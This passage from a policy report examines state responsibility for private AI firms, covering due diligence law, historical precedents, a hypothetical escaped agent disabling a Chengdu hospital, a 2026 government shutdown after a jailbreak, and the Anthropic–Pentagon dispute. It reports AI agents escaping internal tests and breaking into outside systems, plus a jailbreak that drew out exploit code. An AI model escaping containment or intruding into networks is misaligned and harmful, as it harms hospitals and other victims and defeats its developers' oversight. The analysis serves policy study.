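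A state can also be at fault for failing to restrain private people, even if it didn't direct them. The leading case began in 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. In its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships, though it did not decide who had laid the mines. The court held that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

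Lawyers call the resulting duty due diligence. A government meets it by making reasonable efforts, even if they fail, so harm from its territory is not by itself a breach. In the Corfu judgment, the court expressly refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. *Due diligence*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands among the states that treat it as binding. Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm. Argentina said in 2020 that no such obligation existed in cybersecurity. The page does not list the United States among the states that accept a binding duty.

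China's position, published in 2021, uses firm language, saying that no state "shall" knowingly let its territory be used for digital activities that undermine "national security or interests". "Interests" could cover almost anything, whereas the Czech Republic limits the duty to serious harm, such as malicious activity that disrupts hospitals.

The states that accept the duty also differ about what a government has to know. Australia refers to a state that "is aware" of a wrongful act and can stop it. Austria includes cases in which the state should have known, and says that the state must at least inform the injured state. Australia would have struggled to apply its own standard to the Medicare case, since nothing on the public record shows that the US government knew about the intrusion before the Australian government did. OpenAI knew in August, but a company's knowledge is not automatically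 attributed to its government.

Laws that make firms report incidents to their home government could change this. A government that received OpenAI's report in August could no longer claim ignorance in September, and under Austria's reading it would have to warn the victim. Chinese firms already report serious incidents to their government, so Chinese officials might find it harder to claim ignorance than American officials would.

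Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents developed on their territory. It notes that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, while agents may act unpredictably. Unpredictability was a stronger defence before 2026. An American official can still say that nobody predicted an intrusion into a particular hospital, but can no longer say that nobody knew agents might break into outside systems. Austria treats due diligence as a standard that may change with technology and new assessments of risk, so each reported incident gives a future victim more evidence to cite.

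### The *Alabama*

Britain once paid a large sum for failing to stop a private company. It was neutral in the American Civil War, but the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, ordered warships from British shipyards. The Laird shipyard near Liverpool built one of them, the *Alabama*, in 1862. American diplomats sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but the papers sat for days with a law officer who had fallen ill. The ship sailed on 29 July, shortly before the order to detain it arrived. It took on its guns near the Azores and captured or destroyed more than 60 northern merchant ships.

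The shipyard nearly caused a worse crisis in 1863, when it was finishing two armoured warships for the Confederacy. The American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, warned that letting them leave would mean war. The British government had already decided to hold the ships and later bought them for its own navy.

For years Britain refused to pay for the *Alabama*'s captures. In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed to arbitration, and wrote into their treaty a rule that a neutral state must use "due diligence" to stop such ships. Britain denied that this had been the law in 1862 but let the arbitrators apply it. In September 1872 they ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold, and it did. They also rejected Britain's argument that its laws had given officials too little power to stop the shipbuilders.

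Legal writers were coming to a similar view. Jensen and Watts quote Robert Phillimore, a former legal adviser to the British Crown, who wrote in 1871 that a government could become responsible for its subjects' acts by "knowledge and sufferance".

The arbitrators' view that weak domestic laws are no excuse matters most for AI. If that view still holds, Washington could not defend itself by saying that Congress had never given officials the power to stop a dangerous test. But the comparison makes a complaining state's position look stronger than it would be. Britain had received specific warnings about a ship built for war, while an AI firm may not know that its agents have escaped. Britain and the United States also took ten years to settle the dispute, and did so only because both had come to want a settlement.

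### Satellites and Starlink

Governments adopted a stricter rule for outer space before private companies had done much there. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, the United States wanted to allow private companies, and they compromised on Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. It makes a state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, even when a private company carries them out, and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise the company.

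China relied on this rule in December 2021, when it told the UN that its space station had been forced to move twice that year to avoid satellites from Starlink, an internet service owned by the American company SpaceX. China reminded other states that they were responsible for their companies' activities in space. The United States replied in January 2022 that the satellites had not come close enough to require an emergency warning, and that it knew of no earlier Chinese attempt to raise the problem. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that its officials had sent several emails and received no reply.

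China knew to address its complaint to the United States, and the United States answered for SpaceX's satellites, without either government having to argue about whether the company was an arm of the American state. They still disagreed about what had happened and who had ignored whose messages, but the complaint didn't lead to compensation or a crisis.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

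Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing at an American firm, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and disables its scheduling system. Doctors postpone operations, and investigators trace the traffic to an American data centre. The last column of the table is hypothetical because no space treaty applies to AI.

| What Washington did | Ordinary international law | If a rule like Article VI applied to AI |
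|---|---|---|
| Knew nothing, and had no reason to know | Not responsible | Responsible for the firm's conduct |
| Ignored a Chinese warning while the agent was still active | In breach of due diligence, if that duty binds states in cyberspace | Responsible for the firm's conduct and for poor supervision |
| Directed the intrusion | Responsible under Article 8 | Responsible |
| Adopted the intrusion as its own afterwards | Responsible under Article 11 | Responsible |

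The case in the first row is the most likely, and ordinary law gives Beijing little recourse in it. Beijing could ask Washington to stop the agent, share the firm's logs and help restore the system. If Washington did so promptly, China would have no good legal case against it. If Washington refused, China could claim a breach of due diligence and take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the responsible state comply. Denmark and the Czech Republic say that a failure of due diligence can justify such a response. The International Law Commission's articles rule out force as a countermeasure. Washington would probably reply that it was not bound by a duty of due diligence.

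The hospital might have better luck suing the firm, perhaps in an American court. A new California law stops companies that develop or use an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology (Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026)). The firm could still argue that it took reasonable precautions or that nobody could have foreseen the intrusion. A lawsuit could pay for the damage, but it would take years, and Chinese leaders would have to decide within days whether they were under attack.

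A rule like Article VI would settle whether Washington had to answer for the firm's agent, and it would give American officials a strong reason to supervise the firm before anything went wrong. Lawyers disagree about how far Article VI goes. Some read it as making every private act in space the state's own, while others read it as mainly a duty to supervise. On the broader reading, such a rule would make the United States responsible for the damage in Chengdu even if its officials had first learned of the agent from the Chinese ambassador.

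That could make an accident more dangerous. Beijing would have stronger grounds for countermeasures from the first day, and the Chinese public might take an American admission of legal responsibility as a confession that Washington had ordered the attack. Much would depend on whether Chinese leaders believed the explanation. Under either set of rules, they would still need evidence from the firm's computers, which only the firm or the American government could provide.

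## Are AI firms really beyond their governments' control?

Washington's ability to stop an American firm's AI agent in a Chengdu hospital, and to prevent a repeat, depends on four separate powers that a government may have over a firm: knowing in advance what the firm is about to do, forbidding it beforehand, stopping it afterwards, and speaking for the firm abroad. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could shut down a company's best model within hours, but it still often learns of trouble from the companies themselves. The Chinese government has more legal power over its firms, but it cannot recall a model once a firm has published the weights.

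### What Washington hears before a launch

The American government learns about new models mainly because companies choose to tell it. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

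The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review instead. The White House had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but postponed it over worries that the order would make American firms less competitive. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, runs the review's classified tests (Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)).

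Trump also expressly disclaimed any power to require companies to get a licence or permission before releasing a model, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. A company that skips the review therefore breaks no law, and officials who dislike what they find cannot use the order to block a launch. In practice, companies may feel less free. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access whether or not the law requires it.

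### Three weeks without Fable

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to trusted partners who would use it to defend computer systems. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

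At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

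The order came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on sensitive technology. These controls had covered the chips and tools used to build AI for years, but this was the first known case of the government applying them to a particular frontier model on national security grounds (National Law Review).

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Security researchers call this jailbreaking. The Amazon team had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

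Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable did not keep this ability out of China. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

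The company accepted government control in principle. Two days before the order, it had called for officials to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. But it wanted Congress to create that power, with a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts.

Most of the detail in this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial. The government has published little of its own evidence. The Cairo Review says officials may have had secret information about Chinese access to Mythos, but considers this unlikely to have been the main reason.

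On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to notify officials of serious jailbreaks.

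### Stopping is easier than foreseeing

The order showed that the American government could take a model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. The government used general export-control powers, not a law written for AI. Anthropic complied and the government relented within three weeks, so no court seems to have decided whether those powers extend that far.

The same power could be useful in a crisis. If the launch of a model frightened Beijing, Washington could have it switched off while the two governments talked. But an export order would be a poor way to do this, because it bars only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans, including those in the armed forces, could have kept using Fable. Chinese leaders might then have thought that Washington was keeping a weapon for itself.

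The shutdown was possible only because Anthropic keeps its weights secret. No order could recall published or stolen copies, or undo an intrusion an agent had already made.

The episode also gives little reason to think that officials can foresee problems. Government experts had helped test Fable's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found the weakness, and the order came three days after the launch. A month later, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. The June review covers models that companies are about to release, so it would not necessarily have caught a dangerous test. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) similarly argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that regulators have focused on the terms on which firms release models and paid too little attention to how firms run and contain them.

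Still, a government that can stop a model can use the threat to get information. In June Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune noted that the risk of another shutdown could stand in its way. A company in that position has good reason to let officials test its models early. Other developers were also watching. Days after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a restricted group of approved partners while federal agencies tested it, and OpenAI agreed, according to Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*

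Officials had thus gained something close to a power to forbid launches, even though Trump had disclaimed such a power two weeks earlier. But this power depends on companies believing the threat, and nobody has settled who is allowed to make it. The Cairo Review argues that in the Fable case, intelligence agencies, White House officials, AI developers and cloud companies appear to have improvised a decision together.

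### The supplier that refused the Pentagon

The US government found it easier to stop Anthropic from doing something than to compel it to act. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, under a Pentagon contract that barred their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

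On 27 February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in military systems created a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

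Fried explains that the Pentagon reacted so strongly because a supplier that might withdraw its product in the middle of an operation is a weakness, however good its motives. Terms such as "autonomous weapon" are also vague, and the Pentagon thought that elected leaders and commanders should interpret them, not company executives. Anthropic held that developers share responsibility for how customers use their systems.

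The company challenged the Pentagon's two designations, which rested on different laws, in separate courts, and the rulings differed. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation. The court found that the law behind that designation, which concerned sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The judges held that the law behind it did not require a bad motive, so the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

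The judges in Washington had some evidence that the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the ruling would let the government punish any contractor whose restrictions it disliked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

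The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, but it could not make the company drop its limits. This is good evidence that an American AI firm can defy its own government, and in principle it could reassure Beijing. However, the company and the government were never fully separate. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and says that Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency. Those reports would probably matter more to a Chinese official who read them than the lawsuits would.

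### Self-policing and state laws

The main federal response to that summer's intrusions was another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It created no new legal requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

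The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an independent auditor would assess it, and a committee of independent board members would oversee both. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

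Under these commitments, the team and the auditor report to the company's own board. The commitments do not oblige a firm to tell Washington that an agent has escaped, or to delay a launch. The signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" for Congress to turn their promises into law (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027.

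Two US states have gone further by requiring companies to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a 72-hour deadline.

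These laws would help less in an international crisis than their deadlines suggest. Under California's law, as the legislature passed it in 2025, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare intrusion, and a company could lose its weights to Chinese spies without having to report the theft to the state.

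When a company does have to report, it reports to state emergency managers, who have no role in foreign policy and are allowed but not required to pass the report on to Washington. The state laws may not last in their present form. A bipartisan draft bill published in June would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would write much of the accord into federal law.

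### How Beijing steers its companies

China's government can make developers register AI services before offering them to the public. It also influences companies through security reviews, government contracts, access to computing power and Communist Party channels. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials can have a large say in what a company does even if private investors own it.

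Chinese reporting deadlines are also much shorter. Under national rules in force since November 2025, most organisations that run computer networks have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and those running critical infrastructure have one hour. It is less clear whether a company must report when its own agent breaks into someone else's network abroad.

A separate regulation from 2021 requires makers of network products to report software flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days, and restricts who else can learn of them. For example, a Chinese researcher who finds an undisclosed flaw in an American program may tell the program's maker but no other foreign organisation.

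AI has made these rules more important because models can now find large numbers of flaws. The Chinese developer Z.ai published a ledger of vulnerabilities found by its model GLM-5.3, and said the ledger contained only flaws that were already public. It later removed the ledger, and its website now says that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Homeland Security Newswire infers that Beijing may prevent laboratories from disclosing information even when they want to. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that an official ordered the removal. Z.ai may have decided on its own that publishing was not worth the risk.

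There is little public evidence about how often Chinese AI firms surprise their government, because foreigners can rarely tell what officials knew and when. Tencent admitted responsibility for the agents that targeted Alibaba's map service only after outside researchers exposed them, but it may already have told the authorities.

The clearest case of a Chinese technology company surprising the state involves the ride-hailing company Didi, not a frontier AI developer. In June 2021 Didi sold shares in New York, although the internet regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. Beijing failed to prevent the sale, but within days the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion.

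Closing an AI company as punishment would do less to stop the use of many Chinese models, because it does not affect published weights already on computers in Brazil or Texas. In this respect, Washington has more power than Beijing to shut down its companies' models.

Beijing also has reasons not to use all its power. Its AI firms need talented engineers, foreign customers and room to experiment, and officials could deprive them of all three by interfering too much. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, but an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services.

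The two governments also differ in how they speak for their firms. China's Commerce Ministry responded when American officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, whereas OpenAI itself apologised to Australia's parliament after its agent broke into the Medicare portal. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI vice president, has suggested an American-led system of global AI governance that might include China, while the administration talks of American dominance, so officials in Beijing might reasonably wonder whether to listen to him or to the administration.

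| Power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Know in advance | Depends largely on voluntary reviews and company promises | Stronger, through registration and rapid reporting, but unclear for internal tests |
| Forbid beforehand | No general legal power, but companies have agreed to requests | Yes, for public services in China, and informal pressure elsewhere |
| Stop afterwards | Proven in June 2026 for a model its developer kept secret | Strong against companies, but useless against weights they have published |
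| Speak for the firm abroad | Seldom tries, and has been in court against one leading firm | Readily defends its firms, but has difficulty showing that they act independently |

### Will governments take over the laboratories?

Some people expect governments to solve these problems by taking over the companies. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some kind of project to build superhuman AI. He doubted that a start-up could handle such a technology or protect it from foreign spies.

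The companies have themselves strengthened the case for state control. The Cairo Review argues that a firm accepts the central argument for it by saying that its model is too dangerous for ordinary sale. The military may also come to depend so heavily on a model that commanders will not tolerate a supplier who can refuse their requests. A Chinese breakthrough could also push the government toward taking control, as could a major training run that officials learned about too late.

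US politicians have shown small signs of interest in state ownership of AI. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to possible nationalisation of the most advanced AI, and in early June Trump spoke of the government owning shares in leading laboratories, as it already does in the chipmaker Intel.

The Cairo Review nevertheless argues that formal nationalisation is unlikely without a severe shock. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution, and the laboratories' contracts for chips, energy and cloud computing would complicate it further. Washington could instead treat the laboratories like weapons manufacturers, which stay private but work in secure facilities and give the government priority in an emergency. Beijing has even less need to seize companies because it can already instruct them. It would probably seize one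 only if the firm became both indispensable and unmanageable, or in an acute emergency such as a war over Taiwan.

The events of 2026 fit this view better than Aschenbrenner's. The Pentagon stopped using Claude and did not try to seize Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted its order after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, without taking a share in the company. But both disputes happened in relatively calm conditions, so they are weak evidence of what a president would do after an AI agent had blacked out a city. If Washington suddenly seized a laboratory, Chinese officials would want to know what it had found there, and the takeover could itself set off a crisis.

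### The control dilemma

The more visibly a government controls its AI firms, the more reasonable it is for a rival state to treat the firms' actions as the government's own. If the American government gained the power to inspect and block every new model, for example, a Chinese official who heard about a launch would know that Washington had examined the model and allowed it.

Stricter supervision of AI firms can prevent accidental intrusions, but it gives the victims of any intrusion that still occurs more reason to suspect an attack. Imagine that AI agents from American companies break into ten foreign systems in a year, nine times by accident and once on the orders of an intelligence agency. A victim with no other evidence should think there is a 10% chance that someone ordered the intrusion. If stricter supervision cuts the accidents to three and the agency still orders one intrusion,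 the chance rises to 25%. With only one accident, it is 50%.

The June order has made Washington's position harder because American officials can no longer plausibly claim to be powerless over a model that runs on an American company's servers. Each model they leave running now looks like their choice. According to Fried, even in France, a US ally, a government advisory council called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch".

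Foreigners may also think that Washington has more control than it does. The June executive order set up a voluntary review in which companies give the government access to new models before release, but Fried's own report, published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, states that the order requires this access. A Chinese analyst could easily make the same mistake. The NSA's part in the review adds to the suspicion, because the agency also breaks into foreign networks. Beijing cannot tell whether the NSA is checking that a model is safe or finding out how to use it.

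The Cairo Review describes how suspicion between China and the United States could reinforce itself. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as a sign of militarisation, and American analysts see Beijing's steering of Chinese companies the same way. Each government then has a reason to draw its own companies closer, which seems to confirm what the other believed.

Supervising its firms less would not solve Washington's dilemma. A government that knows nothing about an escaped agent cannot warn the victim, and its promise to prevent another escape has little credibility. If Beijing already regards American firms as extensions of the state, as Chinese military researchers did after AlphaGo, it will blame Washington for the firms' accidents whether or not Washington supervises them.

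Some kinds of control are less incriminating than others, however. If the law requires companies to report incidents, officials learn what has gone wrong but get no say in what the companies do next. Classified tests and engineers working inside a spy agency suggest that the government wants the model for itself. Chinese officials would more easily believe that an incident was an accident if the firm's only link with Washington was a duty to report such incidents.

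## Does private ownership make crises worse or easier to contain?

There are three main reasons to think that private ownership makes crises easier to contain. If a rival government believes that an AI firm acted without orders, it can treat the incident as an accident, and neither government has to retaliate to save face. Firms also sell their models, which lets foreigners see what the models can do, and new technologies have seldom led straight to war. But private ownership could also make crises worse. A government can use a firm to hide a secret order, and firms often gain from exaggerating and may make military decisions that no government has approved. The evidence mildly favours the view that private ownership helps contain small incidents in calm times, but almost none of it comes from a serious confrontation.

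### Room to call it an accident

Governments sometimes keep quiet about hostile acts to stop them from growing into larger wars. *Secret Wars* (Carson 2018) argues that leaders hide their part in foreign conflicts for this reason. Secrecy protects leaders from hawks at home who would demand a stronger response.

A government's enemies often help it hide its military actions. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. American officials knew but did not tell the public, which might have demanded a wider war. Carson calls this collusion, although the two sides seldom agreed on it explicitly, according to a review of his book in the national security publication Lawfare.

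A company's accident gives governments a better excuse for restraint than the ones Carson studied, because the excuse may be true. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing could demand an apology from OpenAI, and Washington could promise to investigate. Neither government would have to back down, because neither would have threatened the other.

Even an implausible denial can reduce public support for retaliation. In one set of survey experiments, Americans read that warships had sunk two American oil tankers and that independent observers thought the warships looked Iranian. Support for air strikes was 22% lower if Iran denied the attack than if it claimed responsibility. But when respondents also read about satellite images and intelligence that pointed to Iran, a denial reduced support for retaliation by less than a quarter as much.

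Carson's argument fits AI firms badly in one respect, because it depends on both governments keeping the matter out of the news. They cannot do this if a firm announces a launch or outside researchers discover its agents, as they did on the German wiki. The governments would still have the excuse, but they would have to offer it to an angry public.

### Why the excuse might fail

States have made claims of private responsibility less credible by using nominally private groups as cover. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) cites China's maritime militia, which uses purpose-built "fishing boats", and Russia's supposedly independent "patriotic hackers". An official who has watched governments use such groups may not believe that an American firm's AI agent escaped by itself.

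Deniability can also provoke a harsher response. If a government can escape blame by acting through others, the victim may decide that the attacks will stop only if it punishes that government. After 2001, the Bush administration held states responsible for terrorist groups operating from their territory. Similarly, if Beijing cannot tell which American AI agents escaped and which ones an intelligence agency sent, it might hold Washington responsible for all of them.

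This suspicion falls more heavily on rivals than on allies. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* describes an experiment in which 2,025 Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack when the attacker's identity was uncertain. But they gave the benefit of the doubt less often to suspected rivals than to allies, which benefited from existing goodwill. That may help explain why Australia accepted OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach so calmly, and it suggests that China would accept such an account less calmly.

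### What buyers can see

Satellites can show a government roughly how much computing power its rival has. But Oscar Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that it is far harder to tell from a distance what programs a data centre is running. He treats this uncertainty as an example of the private information that, in Fearon's theory, can lead states to war.

Commercial competition removes some of the uncertainty about what a rival country's AI can do. A firm that wants customers has to let them use its model, and some of those customers will be foreign engineers who test it carefully. They would have no such access to a secret government project. In July 1945, for example, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb, but only because he had spies in the project.

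However, foreigners learn this much only if the firm releases its model, which private firms do not have to do. Delaney expected developers to keep their most advanced models to themselves for longer, and Anthropic later did so with Mythos. Delaney also warns that more information could increase the risk of war, because a government might learn that its rival is further ahead than it had thought.

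Firms' statements about their models can also mislead foreign officials. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passages of text, but withheld the full version, saying people might misuse it. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have been sincere, but calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, which can attract investors and recruits. A foreign official who took the first announcement at face value would have overestimated GPT-2.

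Governments also exaggerate their capabilities. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had very few that could reach the United States. But Khrushchev was trying to influence Washington and could change his message if it had the wrong effect, whereas a chief executive talking to investors may not be thinking about how Beijing will react.

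### Would it look like an ordinary product?

Delaney's essay also considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks that a country that built it alone would have a better than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and that its rivals might go to war to prevent this. Two readers disagreed in the comments.

One reader who had investigated the same question put the chance below 10%, largely because, like Fearon, they doubted that AI could reliably stop a nuclear-armed country from striking back. Other governments would probably be just as sceptical, so they would not see a rival's success as nearly enough reason to attack.

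The other reader expected even superintelligence to look mostly like "a benign commercial product". Its military uses would be almost invisible at first and grow slowly, so it would look to foreign governments more like the spread of computers through the armed forces than the development of nuclear weapons. They conceded that this might change if a great power built a gigantic army of robots.

A series of small releases weakens the preventive motive because each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. But the prediction about invisible military uses already looks doubtful. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, seven months after *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* appeared in September 2025, was mostly about hacking. The readers have so far been right about the reaction, since the responses Beijing reportedly considered were economic.

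### What Sputnik caused

The launch of Sputnik, the best-known technology shock of the Cold War, did not lead to war. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit, using a version of a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The physicist Edward Teller said that America had lost a battle more important than Pearl Harbor.

President Eisenhower was calmer. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the United States had far more long-range bombers. Some of his officials even saw an advantage, because the Soviet Union had sent a satellite over other countries without asking and would find it harder to object to American spy satellites flying over its own territory.

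The United States responded mainly by spending money. In 1958 it created NASA and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and Congress passed a law to fund the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

Some of the effects were more dangerous. Washington offered medium-range missiles to its European allies, and those it placed in Turkey became part of the bargaining in the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev also tried to exploit his apparent lead. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to withdraw their troops from West Berlin, which started a serious crisis. He had other reasons, including the flight of East Germans through the city, but many historians think the new respect for Soviet missiles made him bolder. A technology shock may therefore contribute to a crisis a year later by changing what leaders are willing to demand.

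A government launched Sputnik, so it is better evidence about technology than about private ownership. It also surprised a president who had a secure nuclear force and good secret intelligence. A leader who lacked either might have found it harder to wait before responding.

### Starlink and Crimea

A private firm may also have to decide whether a military operation goes ahead. In September 2022, Ukraine sent drone boats carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, and relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites to guide them. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast.

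Isaacson corrected this within days of the first press reports. Starlink had not been active there, although the Ukrainians thought it was. They asked Musk to turn it on for the attack, and he refused because he feared the attack would cause a major war. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore.

Musk later said that he would have turned the service on if President Biden had ordered it, but that no order came. A businessman therefore decided, on his own judgement of the risk, whether an attack on a nuclear power's fleet could go ahead.

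Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with drones the month after Musk refused its request. Russia responded with missile strikes on Ukraine and left a grain-export agreement for a few days, but did not attack any NATO country. Musk may therefore have overestimated the danger, which weakens the argument that private ownership prevented an escalation. If he had agreed, however, Moscow might have blamed Washington for an attack that depended on an American company. An AI firm could face a similar choice if a country at war asked for help with hacking.

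### How people say they would respond

No experiment has tested how leaders would react to an AI firm's accident, but researchers have asked people in several experiments how they would respond to cyberattacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans for a 2019 study. In each of its nine scenarios, someone attacked an American power plant by cyber, conventional or nuclear means, causing economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout (Schneider 2018, slides, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*).

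Support for retaliation depended on the means of attack, even when the damage was the same. Kreps and Schneider report on the political science site Good Authority that 42% of respondents supported air strikes after a cyberattack that killed thousands of people, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one. The public is therefore more restrained about cyberattacks, but 42% is still a large share.

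The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes crisis games in which the players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and use diplomacy. In a related survey of 800 people, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted an escalatory cyberattack. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, quotes Schneider as saying that researchers were coming to agree that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory".

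Leal and Musgrave (2023) found in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* that Americans wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals and civilian hackers. An AI firm that lost control of an agent would probably seem closer to the civilian hackers, as long as people believed the firm had acted alone.

### The West Point experiment

Sukin and Hedgecock tested the effect of state links more directly. They asked 735 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to imagine an attack in Somalia that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight civilians. Each cadet read that the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Some cadets read about an armed attack and others about a cyberattack. They then chose one response from a list ranging from doing nothing to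 an armed attack on a state.

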